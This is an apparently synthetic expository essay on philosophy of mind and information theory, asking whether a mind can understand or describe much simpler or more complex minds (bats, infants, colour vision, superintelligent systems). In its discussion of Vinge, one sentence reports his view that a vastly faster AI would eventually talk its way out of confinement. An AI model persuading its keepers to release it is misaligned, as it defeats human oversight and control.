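# How minds understand and describe states far simpler or more complex than their own

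## What it means to understand a simpler or more complex mind

Minds differ widely in what they can perceive, remember and work out. Philosophers, psychologists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked, mostly in separate literatures, whether a mind can understand what goes on in a much simpler or more complex one, and whether it can describe what it understands. These questions apply to an adult thinking about infancy, a person about a dog, an expert about a beginner and, in more speculative writing, a human about a machine far more capable than any human.

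An attempt to describe a much simpler or more complex mind can fail because of a limit in the speaker or in the listener. Suppose someone asks an adult what it was like to be a newborn. The adult was once a newborn, and now has a large vocabulary and decades of practice in describing feelings, but doesn't remember the experience. Now suppose someone asks a superintelligent system (an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) to tell a human what it is thinking. Even if the system can access the thought and answers honestly, the human may be unable to understand the answer.

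Both cases involve a *capability gap*, a large difference between two minds in what they can represent, distinguish, hold in memory or infer. Whether one mind can understand the other depends on the kind of gap and on what "understand" means.

### Mental states and how they feel

A mental state is a condition that a mind is in at some time, such as being in pain, believing that it is raining or hearing a tone. Functionalists identify each mental state by its causes, its relations to other mental states and its effects on behaviour. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, pain is the state that results from a cut or a burn, produces the belief that something is wrong and the desire for relief, and leads to groaning and pulling away. This definition appeals to people comparing very different minds because an observer can look for the same pattern in a creature that cannot speak.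 Critics object that it leaves out how pain feels. They say they can conceive of someone who has a state that plays the whole role of pain but who feels nothing.

A mental state has a felt side, called *phenomenal consciousness*, when there is "something it is like" to be in that state. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* describes Nagel's notion of a conscious state as perhaps the most common in current use. Using the bat as his example, Nagel argued that humans cannot grasp, from the bat's point of view, what it is like to navigate by echo.

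The word "conscious" has other meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) describes half a dozen for mental states alone. Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, is the one most easily confused with phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in Block's sense if its information is generally available for the organism to use, whether or not the state feels like anything. The two opening cases differ on this point. The question of what it was like to be a newborn is about feeling, but a complete answer to the question of what a superintelligent system is thinking could consist of the information the system is using and the conclusions it is drawing. A listener could accept that answer without deciding whether the system feels anything.

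Phenomenal consciousness also covers more than raw sensations such as the taste of wine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes much of how experience is organised in space, in time and by concepts, as well as the experience of oneself as someone who acts. An adult who tries to imagine an infant's experience by removing the words from their own may therefore get it wrong, because what remains is still organised like an adult's.

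### Three senses of "more complex"

One mind may be more complex than another because it can be in more distinguishable states. A mind that registers ten independent features, each present or absent, can be in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states. With twenty features, it can be in 1,048,576. A mind may also be more complex because it has more concepts. Someone with the concept of a prime number can have thoughts that better eyesight alone would not make possible. Finally, a mind may be more complex because it has more working memory (the material it can keep in mind at once), more speed, and more depth of inference (the number of steps it can chain together before losing track).

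A dog's mind can be more complex than its owner's in one respect and simpler in another. The dog can tell apart smells that seem identical to its owner, so it has more distinguishable states for smell, but it lacks the owner's concept of an electron. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) describes and criticises the philosopher Colin McGinn's view that the structure of a dog's mind permanently prevents it from grasping the properties of electrons. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at enormous speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no, though he allowed that the answer might be different if someone first cleverly rewired the dog's mind. A dog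 that was only sped up would surpass its owner in smell and speed but still lack the concept of an electron.

This is an appeal to intuition, and nobody has run the experiment. But there is a reason for the intuition, which is that speed helps a mind only if it can already build new concepts out of old ones.

Vinge used the dog to separate two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" is more than that, and he found it hard to say what it would be like. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its human keepers, the figure Vinge uses, would do nearly two years of thinking in each minute of their time. The keepers could never keep up with it, and Vinge thought it would sooner or later talk its way out of confinement. But with a written record of its reasoning, they could read any stretch at their own pace and recognise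 each step. Reading slowly would not help them if the mind also used concepts they lacked.

Conitzer describes a gap in concepts from the simpler mind's side, in a story about ants that have humans working for them. The humans' aims fit the ants' own, but the ants' concepts are limited to things like building bridges and defending the colony, so the humans do those jobs and never get to investigate the world scientifically. Having more ants, or quicker ones, would make no difference, because the ants have no idea what else to ask for.

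Intelligence has more than one dimension, but people tend to place minds on a single line. Kelly calls this the most common misconception about intelligence and describes a graph that runs from a small animal at the low end to a genius at the high end, as if intelligence were loudness in decibels. He uses this point to argue that superhuman AI is a kind of myth, but it carries less weight there, because a system could in principle exceed humans on every dimension at once. The point does matter for newborns, because "simpler" describes their concepts better than it describes everything they can tell apart. They have fewer concepts than adults and perceive more slowly and coarsely, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's article on infant consciousness reports that infants start out sensitive to a broader range of categories, including speech sounds, than they later keep.

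### Six things that "understanding" can name

Someone who claims to understand another mind's state may be claiming any of the following:

- *Predicting* what the state will cause, for instance that a hungry baby will cry.
- *Explaining* the state: what brought it about, and through what mechanism.
- *Describing its structure*: what parts it has, how they are related, which other states it resembles and how long it lasts.
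- *Imagining* it from the inside, by calling up something like the experience of being in it.
- *Remembering* it, which requires having been in the state and having kept some trace of it.
- *Conveying* it, so that another mind can then predict, explain, describe or imagine it too.

An anaesthetist who gives a dose can reliably predict that the patient will lie still under the scalpel and wake at about a certain time, without having to imagine what the patient is experiencing, if anything. Surgeons who used ether in the 1840s could make a rougher version of the same prediction without an adequate explanation of why ether worked. A person who has had a migraine remembers it well but may be unable to say what caused it or convey it to a friend who has never had one. A court interpreter who has never had a panic attack can convey a witness's account of one accurately and in detail.

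The six still depend on each other in places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what features consciousness has from the question of how it arises, but notes that nobody can explain how it arises without a clear account of those features. An explanation of a newborn's state has to start from at least a thin description of it.

Unlike the others, remembering depends on a fact about the past as well as on a present ability. In his column *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan says jokingly that he has no need to imagine being such a machine because he remembers it. He says that on a drug trip in 1981 he became the all-powerful computer at the end of time, but adds that he could be wrong, given that he was tripping. An apparent memory is a memory of a given state only if the person was once in that state,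 and its vividness does not establish that. The same is true for an adult who claims to remember infancy.

A feeling of having understood is no better a guide. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish understanding as a connected set of representations that fit the facts from understanding as a psychological grasp of a theory, the feeling that it makes sense. Either can occur without the other. A student may fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and have a false picture of the solar system. Vlerick and Boudry also defend the possibility that people could have a true theory and be unable to make intuitive sense of it. Their examples concern theories of the world, but the distinction also applies to theories of other minds. A parent's easy sense of knowing what the baby feels is a psychological grasp, and it doesn't establish that the parent is right. A human who works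 through a superintelligent system's reasoning line by line and checks it, but never sees why it works, would have the facts without that grasp.

### Looking down and looking up

In the *downward case*, a mind tries to understand or describe the state of a simpler mind, as when an adult is asked about infancy. In the *upward case*, a mind tries to understand or describe the state of a more complex one, as when a human listens to a superintelligent system. Because complexity has several senses, the same two minds can provide both cases. For a dog's owner, understanding the dog's concepts is a downward case, and understanding its sense of smell is an upward one. Conversation between a simpler and a more complex mind also involves both. To explain its thought to a human, a superintelligent system would have to work out what the human can follow, which is a downward task, while the human struggles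 with the upward task of understanding the explanation.

Many people assume that understanding a simpler mind is easy and understanding a more complex one is impossible. They seldom argue for the first claim, which rests on the idea that the larger mind contains everything in the smaller one, so that understanding the smaller mind is a matter of leaving things out. The second claim appears in print more often. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations to superhuman minds ended in the unknowable. Horgan finds the same assumption in Iain Banks's novel *Excession*, whose superintelligent spaceships explore imaginary worlds through a mathematics of their own, and in the film *Her*, where a chatbot outgrows the man who loves it. He also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom God is what mind becomes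 once it has passed beyond human comprehension. These writers describe the limit from a human point of view but don't argue that it exists.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued, first in 1943 and at greater length in *The Sensory Order* (1952), that an agent can explain only objects less complex than itself. As Lewis (2017) reconstructs the argument in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, to explain something is to classify it or build a model of it, and any apparatus that classifies must be more complex than each of the things it classifies. Hayek concluded that the human brain can never fully explain its own workings, let alone those of anything more complex. According to O'Shea (2020), in *Hayek's Spiritual Science*, by 1962 Hayek had divided all of nature into a part less complex than human minds, a part more complex and almost entirely inaccessible to them, and humans and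 their science in the middle.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is true only if classifying a thing means reproducing all its detail. A smoke alarm distinguishes fire from no fire, though it is much simpler than a fire. If such coarse sorting counts as classifying, a simple agent can predict some of what a more complex one will do, or describe part of its structure. Hayek's own conclusion allows for this, since he denies only that a mind can *fully* comprehend its own operations. The argument rules out at most complete explanation, the most demanding form of one of the six achievements, which falls well short of "almost entirely inaccessible."

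The argument also doesn't support the downward half. Its premise is that greater complexity is necessary for explaining something, not that it is sufficient. An agent can have more than enough capacity but no evidence to use it on, which is roughly the position of an adult with no memories of infancy.

The claim that looking up is impossible is also easier to refute than the claim that looking down is easy. A single clear case of a simpler mind managing any of the six with a more complex one would refute the first. "Easy" is vaguer, so it takes a pattern of failures to count against the second, preferably failures by capable people with every reason to get the answer right. One such pattern may be found in medicine. Until the 1980s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many clinicians believed that newborns could not consciously feel pain, and surgeons operated on them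 without anaesthesia.

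## Knowing what a state is like without having had it

The clinicians who doubted that newborns feel pain had once been newborns themselves, but presumably none remembered it, so they had to judge the state from outside. An outsider can often predict or explain a state, but philosophers disagree about whether an outsider can also know what it is like. Most of their examples, such as a bat, a scientist who has never seen colour, and a vampire, are strange rather than simple or complex.

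### The bat

The best-known argument for a limit comes from Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, and because they find their way by a sense that humans lack. A bat shrieks at high frequency, and its brain compares each cry with the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, movement and texture of nearby things. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

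1. If a bat has conscious experience, there is something it is like to be a bat, and facts of this kind belong to a point of view.
2. To form a conception of such a fact, a person has to take up that point of view, at least roughly.
3. People do this by imagination, which gets its material from their own experience.
4. Bat sonar does not work like any human sense, and nothing suggests that it feels like anything humans can experience or imagine.
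5. Humans can therefore form only a schematic conception of what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel argues that imagining having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day shows only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. He says he can't imagine the bat's experience by adding to his own, subtracting from it or combining the two. The point about subtraction matters for understanding simpler minds, because people who think this is easy usually expect to do it by leaving out parts of their own experience.

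Nagel's conclusion is narrower than is often assumed. He thinks people can reasonably say that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, and that sonar is a form of three-dimensional perception. In his view, though, people can't conceive of the specific character of those experiences. He uses "point of view" to mean a type that many individuals can share, and he thinks one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. But the difficulty can arise even between humans, since he doubts that he can conceive of the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth.

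In a footnote, Nagel concedes that imagining another species' experience may be easier than he supposes. Some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to roughly imagine a bat's sonar. This weakens the fourth premise, since some people could then partly imagine what it is like to be a bat. In a later reply to a critic, Nagel denied thinking that humans could know nothing of what it is like.

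The philosopher Kathleen Akins answered Nagel in 1993 with a close look at the bat's brain. Novelli reads her paper, *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, as arguing that objective study brings people closer to an animal's experience, whereas Nagel thought it led them away. Part of her case is the modest claim that an animal's sense organs and nerves limit what it can experience. Monkeys don't detect infrared light, for example, so infrared makes no difference to what they see. If an animal can tell red from green, that suggests a corresponding difference in its experience of colour.

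She also made a bolder claim, which *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* sets out and disputes. Akins thought the evidence suggested that sonar gives a bat something much cruder than the model of objects in space that sight gives a human, though many people assume the two are alike. She imagined a "wingflapper", a tiny pilot inside the bat who reads dials showing a target's range, its direction and how suitable it is as prey. The dials correspond to regions of the bat's auditory cortex. But a simple control system could do the pilot's job, for instance by making the bat turn sharply upward whenever something large looms ahead. If the dials and a few fixed responses explain the flying, there's no need to suppose that the bat represents objects. And if it perceives no objects, Akins argued, it may have no point of view for anyone else to adopt.

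*Strong Neurophilosophy* replies that the evidence on bats' senses, taken as a whole, doesn't support this picture of short loops and reflexes, and that bats, like other mammals, are almost certainly conscious. The step from "no objects" to "no point of view" is also doubtful, because an animal could feel pain or hunger without representing a world of separate things. Akins offered the conclusion tentatively. Her modest claim is that physiology can rule out some accounts of a bat's experience and make others more likely, without enabling anyone to imagine that experience. This claim is more secure, and Nagel could accept it.

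In "A Bat Without Qualities", Akins also questions whether people can separate how an experience feels from what it represents, according to the abstract in Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*. The separation seems possible for a single note or a patch of red light on a wall, but she argues that nobody can say what the purely felt part would be when the scene is complicated. If she is right, people don't know in advance how much a full account of the bat's perception would leave out.

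### Mary and the abilities she gains

Humans lack both the experience of bat sonar and the organs for it. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined someone who has the organs for colour vision and lacks only the experience. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, from the wavelengths that reach the eye to the muscle movements that produce the words "the sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that when she leaves the room and first sees colours, she learns what it is like to see them. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

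Jackson later gave up that conclusion, but the example still bears on what an outsider can know, because Mary has as complete a description as anyone could want. Many philosophers say she lacks acquaintance. Shabasson (2024) explains this view in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, though he doesn't share it. It holds that people know their experiences through a direct relation to them, and some of its defenders deny that this is knowledge of any proposition. That would explain why nobody can tell a person who has never seen red what seeing it is like. An information-theoretic reading treats what Mary lacks as detail lost when a rich state is put into words.

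David Lewis, a philosopher who wanted to keep the view that all facts are physical, gave a different answer in "What Experience Teaches" (1988). He argued that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it and recognise it when she sees it again. A person who has read everything ever written about cycling still can't ride a bicycle, but that doesn't mean the books left out a fact. On Lewis's view, Mary's books didn't leave out any facts either. He also accepted that brain surgery far beyond present techniques might produce the same abilities without her seeing red, so on his account having had a state is the usual way to know what it is like, but not strictly necessary.

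The philosopher Earl Conee objected in 1994 that a person can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. His character Martha has never seen cherry red, but she knows that it lies midway between two reds she has seen, and she is very good at visualising intermediate shades. She therefore has the ability to imagine cherry red, but she doesn't know what it is like until she uses that ability. Conversely, someone with no visual imagination who is staring at a red tomato knows what it is like to see that red, even if they can't visualise it a moment later.

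Knowing what an experience is like therefore probably takes more than the ability to recognise it. The missing part need not be one of Jackson's non-physical facts, because it could be acquaintance with a physical state. Lewis, Conee and, in 1982, Jackson all agreed that Mary's lessons don't give her what seeing red does. Daniel Dennett denied this in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). In his version, someone tries to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her. Nobody has known every physical fact about colour vision, so intuitions about someone who did are weak evidence. They are better evidence about ordinary experts, who plainly don't learn what red is like from textbooks.

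### Deciding about a state before having it

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it also changes what the person cares about. She asks the reader to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent, and it brings new powers and intense new sensations. Friends who have already changed love their new lives, but say that no human can understand what being a vampire is like.

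People often make big decisions by imagining what living through each outcome would be like and judging how good it would be. Paul argues that this method can't work for someone deciding whether to become a vampire. A human can't imagine being a vampire, so can't judge how good it would be, and the bite may also replace the preferences the decision was based on. She thinks the decision to have a first child raises the same problem.

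"Expecting the Unexpected" (2015), by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, discusses the decision to become a parent and argues in reply that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. If nine out of ten people with a reader's tastes and circumstances were glad they had changed, that would be evidence that the reader would be glad too. This evidence is weaker in the vampire case because the people reporting are already vampires. If the change made everyone who went through it approve of it, their reports would be favorable whether or not it was good by human standards. Paul also thinks that a person who decides on such reports alone is no longer deciding from their own perspective.

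The objection still succeeds against the claim that nobody can assess such a state at all. Someone can accurately predict that a new vampire will be glad without knowing how being a vampire feels, because the prediction is about the state's effects. Testimony can't supply knowledge of how the state feels, even if many vampires give it.

### Describing structure instead of feel

At the end of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Nagel suggested a way to understand experience without relying on imagination. His *objective phenomenology* would describe experiences in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He thought one might start by trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. Comparisons such as red being like the sound of a trumpet would be of little use. He thought structural features of perception were more promising, although he expected the description to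 leave something out.

Lee's *Objective Phenomenology* defines a point of view as a set of experiential capacities, which determine what experiences a creature could have. A fact is objective if a creature could understand it from any point of view, and subjective if there are some points of view from which it couldn't. Lee says most facts about what experiences are like are subjective, because the concepts needed to think about them come from having experiences. A person can extend those concepts to some experiences they haven't had. Someone who has seen many blues might extrapolate to a missing shade, and someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet can combine the two into a new experience. But a person can extrapolate only along dimensions they already know, and can combine only parts they already have.

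Structural facts don't have this limit. They are facts about whether something is an experience and how it is organised, such as how many dimensions it varies along, but not about what quality it has. To understand one, a creature needs the general concept of experience, which any creature that has experiences can acquire. It also needs structural concepts such as *part*, *number* and *distance*, which it can have without having had an experience with the structure in question. People understand the idea of a trillion-dimensional space, though presumably nobody has had a trillion-dimensional experience. Lee concludes that structural facts about experience are objective, however alien the experience.

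A *quality space* is the standard example of such a structure. It is a map that places experiences close together when they are alike and far apart when they are not. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe how researchers build one from people's judgements. Participants rate how similar pairs of stimuli are, or pick the odd one out of three. The researchers enter the similarity of every pair in a grid and look for an arrangement of points whose distances fit it. For some features, perceived similarity falls off exponentially with distance, so a similarity *s* corresponds to a distance *d* by the formula *s* = e<sup>−*d*</sup>, or *d* = −ln *s*. With invented ratings for three colours, where 1 means identical, the calculation gives:

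| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Red and purple | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Orange and purple | 0.61 | 0.49 |

If the three colours lay on a line with red in the middle, orange and purple would be 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 apart, and their similarity would be about 0.50. The participants rated it at 0.61. The points therefore form a triangle with a nearly right angle at red, so these three experiences vary in at least two ways. A full set of colours needs three dimensions: hue, brightness and saturation.

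A person blind from birth can understand all of this. Even without the colour names, they would learn that there are three experiences, that these don't vary along a single scale, and which two differ most, but not what red is like. The triangle doesn't even show that the experiences are visual, since three sounds that differ in pitch and loudness could produce the same triangle. Its mirror image also has the same distances. A larger map rules out more alternatives, because human colour space is lopsided and the colours can't trade places. But as Lee accepts, no set of purely structural facts gives the whole character of an experience.

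He argues that they are still worth having. Suppose one family of an alien's experiences has the same structure as human colour experience, while another varies along seven dimensions and has no outer limit. A human who learned this would know something specific about what it is like to be that alien, and could rule out many rival accounts.

Finding out such facts about bats is a separate problem, because bats can't rate similarities on a scale. Researchers can look for the same pattern in the brain, which has had some success in humans. Fleming and Shea report that researchers can tell which colour a person is seeing from activity in two visual areas, V1 and V4, but only the activity in V4 is arranged like the colour space. That result depends on comparing the activity with people's reports. Lee points out that one could know every physical fact about a creature that can't report, and know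 that it is conscious, without being able to deduce whether its experience varies along one dimension or ten. Researchers would have to infer the answer from its behaviour and from principles linking brains to experience, and those principles are still largely missing.

### Fewer colours and more colours

None of these arguments is about complexity. Nagel's depends on how different the bat is from us, and the Mary argument depends on an experience she hasn't had. Colour vision is a cleaner test of whether complexity matters, because the number of dimensions can go down or up while much else stays the same.

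Most people have three types of cone, the cells in the eye used for colour vision, so each light produces three responses. People with dichromacy have only two working types. If two lights produce responses of (5, 3, 2) and (5, 6, 2) in the long-, medium- and short-wave cones, someone with all three types can tell them apart, but both lights produce (5, 2) in someone without medium-wave cones. A person with ordinary vision can therefore drop the missing cone's number to work out which lights a dichromat will confuse. Software that simulates colour blindness uses this kind of calculation to alter photographs.

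The calculation doesn't show which colours the dichromat sees in what is left. Simulated photographs often use blues and yellows, based on reports from a few people with dichromacy in only one eye, who could compare the two views. This is unusually good evidence, though someone with one ordinary eye may not see through the other as a lifelong dichromat does. Subtraction gets further here than Nagel expected it to get with bats, probably because dichromatic and ordinary vision are so alike.

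Imagining a state one hasn't had can go wrong even when that state is simpler than one's own. People called rod achromats have only one working type of light-sensitive cell. The abstract of Akins's "Black and White and Colour" (2014), on Simon Fraser University's page, disputes the idea that they see the world as a black-and-white photograph. A single type of cell can't separate wavelength from brightness. If it gives half a unit of response to each unit of green light and a tenth to each unit of red, then 20 units of green and 100 units of red both produce a response of 10. An achromat's experience therefore still depends on wavelength, but the achromat can't reliably judge how light or dark an object is. Someone with ordinary vision who imagines a grey world will probably imagine being able to judge this.

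Subtraction may have a deeper problem. Fleming and Shea discuss the hypothesis that how any colour feels depends partly on the whole space of colours a creature could experience. On this hypothesis, a creature that could experience only one flash of light, for instance, would not see it as any specific colour. If the hypothesis is right, removing a dimension changes the experiences that remain, so a person with ordinary vision who imagines a world of blues and yellows is imagining the wrong blue. On the rival hypothesis, only relations among experiences the creature is actually having affect how a colour feels. Fleming and Shea propose experiments to help decide between the two.

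Jackson's 1982 paper also describes an imaginary man, Fred, who sees more colours than other people do. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time and says that the piles differ in colour as much as yellow and blue, though everyone else sees only red. People somewhat like Fred may exist. Gabriele Jordan and colleagues (2010) tested women whose genes can give them a fourth type of cone cell. Of 24 who carried the gene for one mild form of colour deficiency, one behaved on every test as though her colour vision had a fourth dimension.

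An ordinary observer with an instrument that measures wavelengths can predict which lights such a person will tell apart, explain why, and place her colours in a four-dimensional space. But the observer can't imagine the extra colours by extrapolating from familiar ones. The missing shade of blue lies between blues a person already knows, while Fred's two reds differ along a dimension that ordinary viewers don't have.

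It is therefore easier to imagine downward than upward when the richer mind has every dimension of the simpler one and more, though a person can still get the simpler state wrong. In *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, McGinn applies similar reasoning to Nagel's example. He argues that bats know what it is like to be human as far as the senses go, because humans have no sense that bats lack. He considers the reply that a bat's intelligence is too limited for it to know this. Whether that reply is right depends on whether such knowledge requires the concept of another creature's experience or only having similar experiences.

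Lee leaves intelligence out of his definition of a point of view. Most animals can't understand advanced mathematics, he says, but that doesn't make mathematics subjective. He concludes that no creature's *senses* prevent it from understanding the structure of another's experience. The structure may still be too large or too abstract for the creature to understand, and Nagel thought that some facts might lie permanently beyond human concepts.

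## How much of an experience survives memory and speech

A person who has just watched a sunset can name a few of the colours and remembers somewhat more than they can put into words, but feels that most of what they saw is missing from both the memory and the description. An experience is *ineffable* to the extent that nobody can recover it from a memory or description of it.

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in 2024) explains ineffability as an ordinary loss of information, though some people take it as evidence that experience is more than what happens in the brain. The paper defines the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount that later processing loses. Both are measured in bits, so an experience can be more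 or less ineffable, and one can ask where the loss happens. The method also puts a number on the difference between two minds, which gives a way to compare understanding states simpler than one's own with understanding more complex ones.

### From brain activity to words

The chain starts with a *trajectory*, the path that activity in working memory follows over a short time. In the model, the same path in the same brain always produces the same experience. The activity then settles into a stable pattern called an *attractor*, which the speaker turns into a message. The message sets off a new trajectory in the listener.

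Similarly, a ball dropped onto a hilly landscape rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it lands in, and its resting place doesn't show where on the slope it started. Ji and colleagues give the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that can appear to face either of two ways. People see one box or the other, never a mixture, and switch between them abruptly.

In 2013, Sussillo and Barak trained an artificial neural network that received brief positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each. It learned to do this with eight attractors, or stable states, one for each combination of three signs. Once the network settles into an attractor, its state records the three signs but not when the pulses came.

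The model's claim that speech and memory receive only the attractor comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain's specialised processes work mostly separately and share information through a workspace of limited capacity. According to the theory, a pattern has to stay amplified for roughly a tenth of a second before speech and long-term memory can use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the theory, attribute this to neurons with long-range connections that amplify a selected pattern and share it across the cortex. They regard several signs of the process in brain activity as well established. But their evidence is about access consciousness, so it concerns what people can report and doesn't settle how much they feel.

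### What each step loses

*Entropy* is the average number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, needed to say which of several possible states occurred. If each state *x* in a set *X* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*). If all the states are equally likely, the entropy is the number of times one can halve the set before a single state remains.

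Suppose a person's working memory can follow 1,024 equally likely trajectories, each of which feels different. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 to 1, so the experience has a richness of 10 bits. The trajectories settle into 16 attractors, with 64 trajectories leading to each, and identifying one attractor takes 4 bits. The person has only four words for the attractors, and each word covers four of them, so a word carries 2 bits.

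The loss at any stage is the *conditional entropy H*(*X*|*Y*), the uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Y* is known. It equals *H*(*X*) minus the information that *X* and *Y* share.

| What is known | Trajectories still possible | Bits kept | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| The attractor | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| The word | 256 | 2 | 8 |

Settling into an attractor loses 6 bits, and choosing a word loses 2 more. A better vocabulary can recover only those last 2 bits. If the speaker used two words in a row, there would be 16 possible messages, enough to identify the attractor exactly, but the listener still couldn't tell which of 64 trajectories led to it. More words can't recover those 6 bits, because the message depends only on which attractor was reached.

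Nobody knows exactly how much of an experience survives memory and speech. Ji and colleagues point out that a message of *n* characters from an alphabet of 256 carries at most 8*n* bits, while the state of a brain depends on the activity of up to about 100 billion neurons. A sentence therefore can't specify a brain state, but we can conclude less about experience, since much of what neurons do may make no difference to how anything feels.

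The same caution applies to the 6 bits. Ji and colleagues prove that attractors carry less information than trajectories whenever several trajectories end in the same place, but not that attractors carry less than experiences do. If the 64 trajectories leading to each attractor all felt the same, the experience would contain only 4 bits to begin with, and the person would lose nothing until they spoke. The model is consistent with those trajectories feeling the same or different.

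### Whether people feel more than they can report

The psychologist George Sperling published the best-known experiments on this question in 1960. He showed people a grid of letters for a fraction of a second, and they could name about four of them. But when a signal after the display indicated one row, they could usually name the letters in it, whichever row it was. They couldn't then name the others, though they said they had seen more letters than they could report.

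Sperling's participants did not know in advance which row he would ask for, so information about every row must have outlasted the display. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits, so a grid of twelve letters holds about 56 bits. A person who names four letters reports about 19 of those bits.

Ji and colleagues suggest that the signal led working memory to settle into an attractor containing the letters of the chosen row, a summary of the grid, and an estimate of how much the summary left out. The other letters were still present in an earlier stage of sensory processing. This would explain how people can truthfully say they saw more than they can report. In the worked example, a person in this position couldn't say which of the 64 trajectories had occurred, but would know there were many possibilities.

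However, an estimate of missing detail doesn't show that the person felt that detail. Some theorists use results like Sperling's to argue that experience overflows what people can report. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) also gives the objection that an experimenter who removes every effect of a state on memory, report and behaviour risks removing the evidence that the state was conscious. This objection is hard to answer, because a person can't report a difference that has left no trace in them. It shows that reports are poor evidence either way, so the 6 bits may still have been felt.

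*From structure to experience* rejects this framing of the question, drawing on the philosopher Spinoza to argue that the felt character of an experience can't be separated from its availability for reasoning and report. It treats richness as one dimension of a single conscious activity. If that is right, models in which memory keeps only part of an already complete experience are wrong to separate felt character from availability. The paper also notes that the evidence for separating the two is contested.

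Some of the lost information may not matter. Ji and colleagues cite a 2012 study of hearing in mice, in which small groups of neurons each responded in one to three distinct patterns, with abrupt jumps between them. The jumps support the idea that brains have attractors. A classifier that knew only which pattern each group was in identified the sounds with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for one that used the full activity. Neural activity can therefore lose much of its detail and still retain almost all the information about which sound the animal heard.

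### Whether bits measure richness

Entropy describes a range of possible states, so a mind that only ever had one experience would have an entropy of zero, however detailed the experience was. High entropy doesn't guarantee detail either. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) argues that two kinds of state can differ radically in felt richness even though the entropy of brain activity rises in both. In one kind, which includes deep meditative absorption and states caused by the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, attention to the senses is suspended and there is little content. In the other, the brain keeps processing full sensory input in fine detail.

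This counts against measuring the richness of experience directly from a brain recording. Ji and colleagues can accept that, since in their model the entropy of brain activity only sets an upper limit on the entropy of experience. But the model doesn't include another way to determine how much of the activity shows up in experience.

Integrated information theory, another theory of consciousness, measures detail by counting only *intrinsic* information, which belongs to the conscious system itself, and leaves out information about the outside world. *The Integrated Information Theory needs Attention* (2024) argues that this makes it hard to explain why waking perception seems more specific than dreaming, since perception probably draws its extra detail from the world. Entropy can also miss this difference, because a dream and a waking scene could come from equally large sets of possible states.

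For communication between two people, Ji and colleagues prefer *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million 1s in a row have a low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*, so it measures how much more information is needed to get from *y* to *x*.

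Measuring richness by the number of bits needed to specify an experience works for a single experience, without reference to a range of others, but it also counts noise as richness. A screen of random black and white dots, a thousand across and a thousand down, takes about a million bits to specify. Most viewers would find it less rich than a photograph that takes fewer bits, and couldn't tell it from another random screen.

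### When the listener has a different mind

Ji and colleagues use an example of two people, Alice and Bob, to explain why they prefer Kolmogorov complexity to conditional entropy. Whenever Alice thinks about tennis, Bob happens to think about Beethoven. The conditional entropy is low, because anyone who knows what Bob is thinking can tell what Alice is thinking. But the Kolmogorov complexity is high, because Bob's thought is nothing like Alice's and it would take a long program to build one from the other.

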